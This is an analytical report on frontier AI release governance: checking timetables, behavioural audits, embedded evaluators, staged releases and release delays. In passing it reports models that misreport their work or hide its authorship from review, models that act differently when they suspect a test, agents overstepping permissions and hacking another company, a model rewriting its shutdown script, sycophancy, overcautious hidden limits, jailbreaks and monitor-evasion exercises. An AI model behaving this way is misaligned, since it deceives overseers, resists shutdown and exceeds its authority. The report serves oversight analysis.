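AI also has no agreed measure of failure. Firefox's developers could count crashes, and drug researchers could count withdrawals and boxed warnings, although Carpenter and the FDA accused each other of missing some. For AI launches, the nearest equivalent is a reversal, which depends on what the public notices and what the company is willing to admit. Counting reversals within days also leaves out harms that take longer to appear. In the study by Downing and colleagues, medicines that had a safety event went a median of 4.2 years before the first one, while all 20 AI launches counted here are less than two years old.

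## Which checks can be made faster without being weakened?

Companies can do most of the work of a release before the final snapshot exists, and software can repeat many of the remaining tests. Testers can't attack the final safeguards until those are finished, so that step probably sets the minimum length of the pre-launch window. But several of the failures of 2025 and 2026 had little to do with testing, and a review lasting days of what the company was about to tell people would probably have caught them.

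### Which steps have to wait for the final model

Automated capability tests are the easiest checks to repeat. Anthropic generally runs evaluations on several snapshots and bases its verdict on both the release candidates and the trend during training. Staff can learn from early results which safeguards they will need while there is still time to build them. But if they also use the results to adjust the training until the model passes, the released version will pass those tests even if it has faults that they don't measure. A company can guard against this by holding some tests back until the final snapshot.

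Trials with human participants are slower, because a company has to recruit experts and find others to grade their work. When a company runs these trials on an earlier snapshot of a model, as Anthropic mostly did for Mythos 5, it could check with little extra work whether the results still apply by running the same automated tests on the snapshot and the final version. If the final version did noticeably better, staff could repeat part of the human trial.

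Some human trials are short enough that a release can wait for them. Anthropic's strongest single piece of evidence on novel biological weapons came from a 16-hour exercise with the final version of the model. Pairs of biologists and AI experts planned how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

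Staff can build safeguard classifiers early, but testers who try to break the safeguards need the finished combination of model, classifiers and standing instructions (the system prompt). For example, Anthropic found that Fable 5 had got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its own app. Developers who connect their own software to the model don't get that prompt, so a test of the app would miss a weakness that remains for their users. Each product therefore needs its own final test.

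Outside testers can split their work in the same way. In 2025 the US government's testers used early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent worked, then attacked the released version, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They found two new security flaws and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. The same split would save time if the attack came before release. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI called "railfree", along with the model's raw written reasoning. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests for deception and sabotage that compared the same model with its pre-release versions.

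### A worked timetable

The durations below are invented. They assume that the company has enough staff to run several steps at once.

| Step | Total days | Days of work before the final snapshot | Days of work after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests and audits | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Trials with human experts | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Building and tuning safeguards | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Attacks on the finished safeguards | 7 | 0 | 7 |
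| Outside evaluation | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Risk assessment | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| System card, launch text and disclosure review | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Executive approval | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 58 | 36 | 22 |

If the company starts everything after the final snapshot and does one step at a time, it launches 58 days later. Starting some of the work early and overlapping the rest cuts this to 13 days. In the shorter schedule, staff finish tuning the safeguards on days 1 and 2, and attackers test them from day 3 to day 9. The automated tests and the outside evaluation run alongside this work. Staff complete the risk assessment and the system card on days 10 and 11, and executives decide on days 12 and 13.

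The attacks take up seven of the 13 days. Doubling the speed of the automated tests would save nothing, because they don't delay the launch. Cutting the attacks from seven days to three would save only three days, because the four-day outside evaluation would then be the longest step.

This schedule also assumes the attackers find nothing serious. If they find a serious flaw on day 9, two days of retuning and a second week of attacks move the launch to day 22. A company that has already promised customers day 13 must then miss that date or skip the second week of attacks.

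Overlapping also leaves the amount of work unchanged. OpenAI's median time between launches in the first half of 2026 was 49 days. A company that launches that often and needs 58 days of work per model must have people working on two models at once.

### Assessing only what has changed

Companies can save time on a risk assessment by starting from the previous one, as Anthropic does. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were less capable than Mythos Preview, the restricted model of April 2026, so Anthropic carried over its earlier conclusion about automated AI research. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, so staff had to assess that risk again. Anthropic relied on an earlier assessment for Opus 5 in July because it judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5.

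If a stronger model can't do something dangerous, a weaker one probably can't either. This reasoning is sound for abilities, but it works less well when more people get access. Anthropic recognised this in the Fable 5 card, where it added two ways a widely available model could cause harm: by undermining research at other AI developers and by undermining decisions in major governments.

Outside evaluators take the same shortcut. METR had found that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it therefore checked whether OpenAI had changed anything critical in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could act on, and found no such change. METR also measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance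 of completing it. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, but the plausible range ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

With a range that wide, several small increases in risk could add up unnoticed. Suppose each new model is 10% riskier than the last, and the company considers 10% too little to justify a full assessment. After seven launches the risk has nearly doubled, though no single increase was large enough to prompt a full assessment. The company can avoid this by comparing each model with the one in the last full assessment and setting a limit on the total change. With a limit of 25%, the third launch would trigger a new assessment.

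Something like this may have happened with AI research at Anthropic. In June, the company concluded that Mythos 5 was below its threshold. One of its two reasons was that it saw no sustained doubling of its rate of progress caused by AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more in the Opus 5.5 system card in September, and at about 1.7-fold in a later card for its Haiku model. METR estimated it at about 1.9-fold in November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

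Her reading is open to dispute. The estimates are uncertain, and METR doesn't attribute the whole speed-up to AI. The last increase came from including unreleased models, but this also means that a comparison limited to released models had understated the change. METR had warned about a related gap in May, when it criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The report was also out of date by then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and so did not apply to Mythos Preview.

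Anthropic hasn't published how many days its shorter assessments take. In the invented timetable, drafting early leaves two days of work from a five-day assessment to do in the window. The method would not have caught the hidden limits in Fable 5, because Anthropic had listed them as a change and assessed their effect on catastrophic risk, not on users' trust. It could have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update only if OpenAI had compared the combined model with its predecessor on a test of sycophancy.

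### Automated behavioural audits

In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model invents situations and plays the user, while another grades how the tested model behaves. Anthropic used such an audit to look for cooperation with misuse, misleading answers, needless refusals and harmful actions the model took on its own initiative. It also tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and used Petri, a publicly available audit tool, to compare its models with other developers' models.

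Because an audit is mostly automatic, a company can repeat it for every snapshot and every change to a system prompt. The companies don't publish how long a full run takes, but one or two days seems a reasonable guess, including time for people to read the worst conversations.

Companies can also borrow each other's tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own behavioural tests on the other's public models in early summer 2025. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, support for misuse, self-preservation and whistleblowing. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched its flattering GPT-4o update without any test for sycophancy. A borrowed test would probably have caught the problem and supported the expert testers' unease with numbers.

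The same method could have helped xAI. Before changing Grok's instructions, staff could have run the old and new versions through simulated conversations with extremists and compared the replies. The accidental return of old code would have been harder to catch, because the audit would have had to run automatically on every software change.

The main weakness is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always mention in its written reasoning. Staff therefore also looked for signs of it in the model's internal activity, and tried suppressing those signals to see how the model's behaviour changed. As training went on, the model also reasoned more often about how a grader would score its answer, though it did this less in ordinary use.

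An audit can reveal real problems even when a model suspects a test, but it can't rule them out, because the model may behave well only because of that suspicion. Companies therefore also need evidence from ordinary work. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 internally before launch, it once claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not. Another time, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. Internal use takes weeks, but it can overlap with the other checks.

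### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which had increased public concern about catastrophic risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of the law.

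Earlier outside tests gave the developer much more control. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Both companies initially also wanted significant control over what embedded evaluators published, according to Reuters reporting carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

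Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

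Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. The evaluators withhold what they learn even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR.

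OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Length | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No end date announced | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Not stated | Needs approval |
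| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
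| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not stated | Will publish some findings; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Depending on the task, OpenAI's assessors can get access to material including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to an OpenAI blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But they have far less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's Slack messages and that only two appear to be allowed to talk to staff.

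Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Those are fair points about a first attempt, but Altman promised more in September. The four tasks are also narrow. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is smaller than METR had proposed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends examining a developer's internal incidents and asking whether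 training might hide evidence of worse misbehaviour.

An evaluator who could read internal discussions might have noticed two of the earlier failures before launch. Anthropic's staff had built several versions of Fable 5's hidden limits and interviewed Claude models about them, so there was plenty of evidence to find. At OpenAI, some expert testers had said the GPT-4o update felt wrong. Under the November terms, an assessor at OpenAI would have learned of such a warning only if it fell within the agreed task and the relevant employees were on the list.

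How long a check takes depends on what the evaluator does. Full investigations are slow. METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, and Apollo's will take four months. Narrow investigations are quicker. METR lists a three-week attempt by one of its own staff and one person from Redwood Research to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. An evaluator already on site could also read a draft system card in a day or two, without delaying a launch that was otherwise ready.

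### Safety cases that keep up with the model

A safety case starts with an overall claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power wrote safety cases long before AI companies did.

Apollo's work at OpenAI shows how several claims can combine into such an argument. Apollo will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert the company's controls, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI says the outside assessments complement its safety cases.

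The claims go out of date at different times. If staff change what training rewards, they must recheck the first claim. If they give a model new tools inside the company, the third claim needs new evidence. Staff who record during development which changes affect which claims can see which parts of the argument a late change has weakened. By launch, they would have a few claims to finish instead of the whole argument to write.

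Fable 5 is a small, real example. When Anthropic replaced the hidden limits, it also had to correct its argument about the risk of undermining other developers' research.

Outside review of such arguments has been too slow to affect launches. On 12 March, 35 days after the launch of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic had given METR five passages redacted from the public version and a draft of an internal critique, and had answered more than two dozen questions. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks after the report. If reviewers saw each claim as staff completed it, they could do most of this work before the final snapshot.

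An argument that keeps changing is hard to review. METR wrote two versions of its review of the February report, one for the text as it stood on 27 April and one for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Companies should therefore freeze and date a copy of their argument at each launch.

A safety case also covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. The developer selects the claims and most of the evidence, which makes the case harder to review.

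The method might have helped most in the dispute that took Fable 5 offline. Before launch, Anthropic could have shown officials a written claim that narrow jailbreaks were tolerable, with a severity scale and results from rival models as evidence. Officials might still have rejected the claim, but the dispute would have taken place before customers depended on the model.

### Checking what users will be told

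None of these methods reliably tests whether users will accept a restriction or understand an announcement. Companies could test this separately. The first three measures below are inferred from the failed launches, while versioned system cards already exist.

The first is an internal register of every restriction that users can't see. Each entry would record what triggers the restriction, what it does to the answer, who is likely to notice, why the company is hiding it, and who approved that choice. The company need not publish everything. For example, it could tell people that a biology filter exists without telling them which words trigger it. Staff could fill in each entry as they build the restriction, which would leave perhaps half a day of checking before launch.

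With the register, a named person would have had to defend secretly weakening Fable 5's answers. That person might have approved it anyway, but could not have treated the secrecy as a technical detail. Comparing the register with the live product would also help find accidents. For 25 days, for example, GPT-5.2 Thinking spent less time on some answers than OpenAI intended.

The second measure is a confidential review by a few people the decision will affect. Anthropic could have shown the hidden limits to half a dozen outside AI researchers. OpenAI could have shown some regular users its plan to remove GPT-4o, and given film studios more time to review Sora 2's copyright rule. Two or three days should be enough to hear the main objections, although changing the plan could take longer.

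Leaks are the obvious risk, and reviewers may also gain an advantage over competitors who learn of the plan later. A company would have to choose reviewers with different interests, including some of its critics. It would also have to record why it rejected any of their advice because, judging by Sora 2, long discussion inside a company doesn't guarantee a better rule.

The third measure is to check the launch announcement and the system card's summary against the full card. An AI model could list every factual claim in the two short texts alongside the passage that supports it, and a person who didn't write the texts could confirm the list in about half a day. For Fable 5, this check would have caught the announcement's wrong claim about matching Mythos 5 and the mistaken risk rating in the card's summary.

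The last measure is a dated record of changes to the card. Anthropic already included a changelog in its card for Opus 4.5, and the changelog for Fable 5 made it easy to see which sections had changed after the protests. But a changelog is a poor substitute for the old text. Anthropic replaced the original description of the hidden limits, so readers now depend on other people's copies. Keeping every version online would avoid this problem and take only minutes.

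*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version for AI systems. Each safety flaw that a developer fixes would get a permanent identifier, much as security flaws in ordinary software do. A hospital could then check whether its system includes a particular fix, and software could automate the check. The paper also proposes that developers publish more of the card in machine-readable form.

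Such records work only if companies describe their changes accurately, which OpenAI did not do in its release notes for the April 2025 GPT-4o update. A changelog could not have prevented that launch, but if OpenAI had disclosed in one that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up ratings, outsiders would at least have known what to test on the first day.

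## Does releasing a model in stages give governance more time?

A staged release gives governance more time only if someone uses that time to test what the public will get. The developer first opens the model to selected users, then widens access as evidence comes in. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did this with leading models in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each spent 13 days in the restricted stage. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos for about two months before launching Fable 5, but the launch still had problems that Mythos users were in a poor position to discover.

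### How the stages are supposed to work

Releasing a model to a small group first limits the damage from undiscovered faults. Suppose a fault spoils one conversation in 10,000. If the first group holds 50,000 conversations, the fault will appear about five times, which may be enough for someone to report it. If the developer instead opens the model to everyone and users hold 100 million conversations on the first day, the fault will appear about 10,000 times before anyone can fix it.

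A staged release also benefits the company, which can show a model publicly before it is ready for everyone. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) describes Argon as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June. The restricted release on 30 September let Google publish competitive benchmark scores while still working on the safeguards. That takes some pressure off the launch date, though customers who have seen the scores will soon ask when they can have the model.

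Waiting between stages works as a launch gate only when the developer says in advance what must be true before the next group gets access, and someone can refuse access if it isn't. For example, the condition might be that outside testers have attacked the finished safeguards for two weeks without finding a universal jailbreak.

### Four releases compared

| Model | Who had it first | Time until wider release | What the developer said would come first | The US government's part |
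|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | Selected organisations, mainly for cyber defence | About two months, from April to 9 June | Stronger safeguards | Approved a list of recipients, according to press accounts |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July | More testing and work with the government | Asked for the restriction and approved customers |
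| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, from 3 September | Days | No condition known | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders, other testers and Google's own staff | 13 days, from 30 September to 13 October | Stronger safeguards in four areas | Had access through its voluntary process |

Anthropic made the most visible use of the interval. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards. The extra time therefore produced safeguards that the public version needed.

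The government shaped the GPT-5.6 release most directly. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) relays a report that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) lists the number of partners as 20. Agencies were still designing the voluntary process under the June executive order, so OpenAI was responding to a request that had no published criteria.

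OpenAI agreed to the request but did not want it to become normal. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, the company also worried that such a process would keep useful tools from developers, security professionals and partners abroad.

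The restriction covered all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the mid-tier Terra. Officials may have had a reason to include Terra, even though OpenAI described it as comparable to GPT-5.5, which it was already selling. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that all three models made strong gains on a test of exploiting software flaws.

Most of what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6's safety came from tests it ran before the preview. It had spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most capable model, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that benchmarks can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for the phased rollout. That is a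 good argument for a preview, but it is unclear what the 20 partners found during the 13-day preview or whether any finding could have extended it.

GPT-6 Astra had the shortest restricted stage, although it was the model that worried OpenAI most. In August, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. When it began the rollout on 3 September, it said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access over the coming days. A few days may be enough to notice a broken safeguard, but partners would have little time to investigate subtler problems. However, OpenAI had spent part of August strengthening controls, and after the wider release it kept the full cyber capabilities limited to a small group of testers.

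Google came closest to stating a condition in public. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reported that, before widening access to Argon, Google wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or web page that hijack the model). Google also wanted to improve its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and harden the closed environments in which the model runs. It named areas of work rather than results that an outsider could check. Google's model card later stated that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi found that wording less than reassuring and complained that the 217-page safety report often gave scores without making clear what they meant.

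Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026), so it could have refused the wider release. It isn't publicly known whether the forum made a fresh decision on 13 October or had approved both stages in September. Releasing the model in stages would have added a second check only if the forum made a fresh decision.

Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026) dates the wider release to 13 October. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that people on the free version of Gemini still had to wait. It also reports Google's finding that its own engineers, when using the model, submitted over 35% more code written by AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. The fall in undone changes is modest evidence of reliability, but the figures mainly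 measure the model's usefulness.

### Selected partners are not the public

Cybersecurity specialists are good at finding cybersecurity problems but may miss problems that arise in other uses. They are unlikely to ask a model "What is protein?", a harmless question that Fable 5 blocked, or to depend on a chatbot for company.

Small groups also miss rare problems. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden limits would affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If it had picked 20 organisations at random, the chance of including an affected one would have been under 2%. It would have needed at least 2,300 for a 90% chance. Real partners aren't a random sample. A group that included large technology companies would have had better odds, but only if those companies had used the model for AI development as well as security.

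A developer can partly solve this by adding a stage for randomly chosen ordinary customers. Software companies do this routinely, and OpenAI did it with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But its trial users liked the flattery, so a representative group helps only if the company measures the right thing.

### Who gets in early

Early access gives the chosen organisations a head start, and the selection rules favour large ones. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the company's Fairwind Program, which offers early access to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds that Google runs background checks on applicants, forbids them to share access, and lets them give the cyber version only to internal security teams,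 whose use they must track. A small hospital with no security team would struggle to qualify, although it may need the help more than a bank does.

The argument for giving selected organisations access first is that defenders need a head start over attackers. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini model product, told CNBC that starting this way puts a model trained for cyber defence "in the hands of defenders as soon as possible", according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. This is a good reason to favour organisations whose software is widely used, because everyone benefits when they fix a flaw, but a weaker reason to favour existing customers. A developer could reserve some places for maintainers of free software and for small public bodies, and could pay a security firm to act for those without specialists.

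### Why early access to Mythos didn't help Fable 5

Fable 5 is the hardest case for anyone who recommends staged release. Selected organisations had used Mythos Preview since April, but their experience prevented neither the shutdown nor the protests over Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. They had worked with the same kind of ability, but not with the product Anthropic was about to sell, which included those limits, an enlarged safety margin and fallbacks.

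The researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards worked for Amazon, which already belonged to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave trusted security partners access to Mythos. But Anthropic had apparently not given Amazon the finished Fable 5 to attack before the launch. If it had, Anthropic and the government could have had their dispute over the jailbreak without cutting off every customer.

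Argon's first stage had a similar weakness. Google gave trusted defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails so that they could use its full abilities. This makes sense for finding and fixing software flaws, but those users could learn little about how well the guardrails would work for the public. Google would have had to test the guardrails separately.

Critics learned about Fable 5's hidden limits from the system card, and early users might never have noticed them. If Anthropic had first released Fable 5 to a small group and published the card the same day, the same critics could have protested while few customers had the model. For problems like this one, publishing the documents early may help more than giving partners early access.

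### Previews without documents, and use before any stage

Developers can also use stages to delay publishing a model card, by calling a release a "preview" and adding users until it is effectively a full launch. Google did much the same with its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro.

California's law limits this, because its exception to launch-day reporting covers only access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A partner who only attacks the safeguards and reports back would seem to fit that exception. A security team that repairs its own software with the model is using it for ordinary work, so the exception is harder to claim. The simplest rule would be for developers to publish the card when outsiders first get access and update it each time access widens.

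Releasing a model in stages does much less to reduce risks inside the company that built it. Voice of Sikkim reported that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it. Teams of Argon agents had looked for ways to save memory across Google's data centres, and the model was helping to rewrite large bodies of code in another programming language. If it had tried to sabotage that work, delaying customers' access would not have protected Google. The developer therefore also needs a check that the model must pass before wide internal use. Internal tests can stop a release, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but by then staff are already exposed to the model.

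### Taking a model back

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The withdrawal disrupted everyone who had come to rely on Fable 5, as well as security teams using the restricted Mythos 5, which also went offline. On 30 June, four days after the government had let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

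Withdrawing a model is much less disruptive during a restricted stage. Twenty partners who know they have a preview can keep their old tools running and switch back to them. Millions of customers can't all do that, so a company that discovers a problem after general release has a stronger reason to argue that the problem is minor.

Staged release no longer works once people have downloaded a model's weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered after its release could produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely. The article adds that users can easily strip the guardrails from downloadable models. Tests that a hosted service could run after launch therefore have to happen before the weights are released.

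### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its free downloadable models, adopted a 12-page policy that still commits it to open weights but allows it to withhold a model it considers too dangerous. In July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that even the most powerful models would be open, according to Russian accounts cited in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026).

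ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's staged release works. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones. It compares them separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still lead in one dangerous area.

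| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against its red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by its ethics committee |
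| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or better | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

The red lines are levels of danger that DeepSeek says a model must not reach. If DeepSeek can't show that a model is far enough below them, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

DeepSeek will also test every model it is considering releasing for download with the filters that protect its online service turned off. In a recent evaluation, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's guardrails on and 40% with them off. The higher figure is the relevant one for downloadable models, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails.

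DeepSeek's policy has both parts of a gate, a stated condition and a committee that can refuse. It also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. But it sets its red lines mainly by expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin, so outsiders will have to trust the committee on the closest decisions.

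DeepSeek's future model cards must at least state which risks it assessed and why it published the model. That would be a change for the Chinese industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

The most important rule for release speed may be that DeepSeek approves online access and downloads separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that permission to offer a model through the website or to developers does not cover publishing its weights. DeepSeek can keep launching hosted models as often as before, see how people use them, and publish the weights later. It can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall published weights, so the hosted service becomes a reversible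 first stage. Customers who need to run the model on their own computers, often because they can't send confidential data to someone else's, have to wait for the weights.

A model's tier can also change when competitors release models. Suppose the strongest downloadable model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival publishes weights that score 70 the next week, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 and DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. This is partly reasonable, since an attacker who can already download the stronger model gains little from the weaker one. But it makes DeepSeek's safeguards depend partly on its least cautious competitor, and the faster other companies publish weights, the sooner each DeepSeek model becomes exempt from the stricter checks.

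## When do labs delay a release, and who should be able to require it?

DeepSeek's ethics committee has the power to refuse a release, but a release review is credible only if it sometimes stops a model the company wanted to ship. OpenAI's review did so in September 2026, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed training the next one. Both companies made these decisions voluntarily. No American agency has a clearly established power to require such a delay, although the government found a way to stop Fable 5. Amodei now wants Congress to create that power.

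### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The company was worried about whether the model stayed within the scope of its permissions and how it reported back to the user. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, explains that a model that stays in scope does only what the user has authorised, and one that reports accurately tells the user what it did, including anything it failed to complete.

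Overstepping instructions does more harm when an AI agent also leaves it out of its report. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space in one folder, and it deletes files from another and reports only that the job is done. The incomplete report keeps the user from discovering the deletion.

OpenAI's leadership has the final say on launches, so it could stop this one or go ahead with it without anyone else's consent. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to stop the launch but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also said that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by the two problems, which makes it hard to judge how far the model fell short.

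OpenAI continued the Astra line, launching GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news. The version number doesn't show whether staff retrained the shelved model or started from a different one. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause, so useful evidence about GPT-6.2 would come from tests its developers had not used to fix it.

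The decision is still the best public sign that OpenAI has kept its promise, made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to let bad behaviour block a launch. But OpenAI had a stronger reason to be careful this time because its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. It might be less willing to stop a launch over a fault that had not recently embarrassed it.

### What Anthropic stopped and what it kept selling

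On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. If he isn't satisfied with progress by January, the company will wait longer.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already switched indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were leaving model-building teams to join them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News'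 *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. The internal delay limits the risk to the company's own systems.

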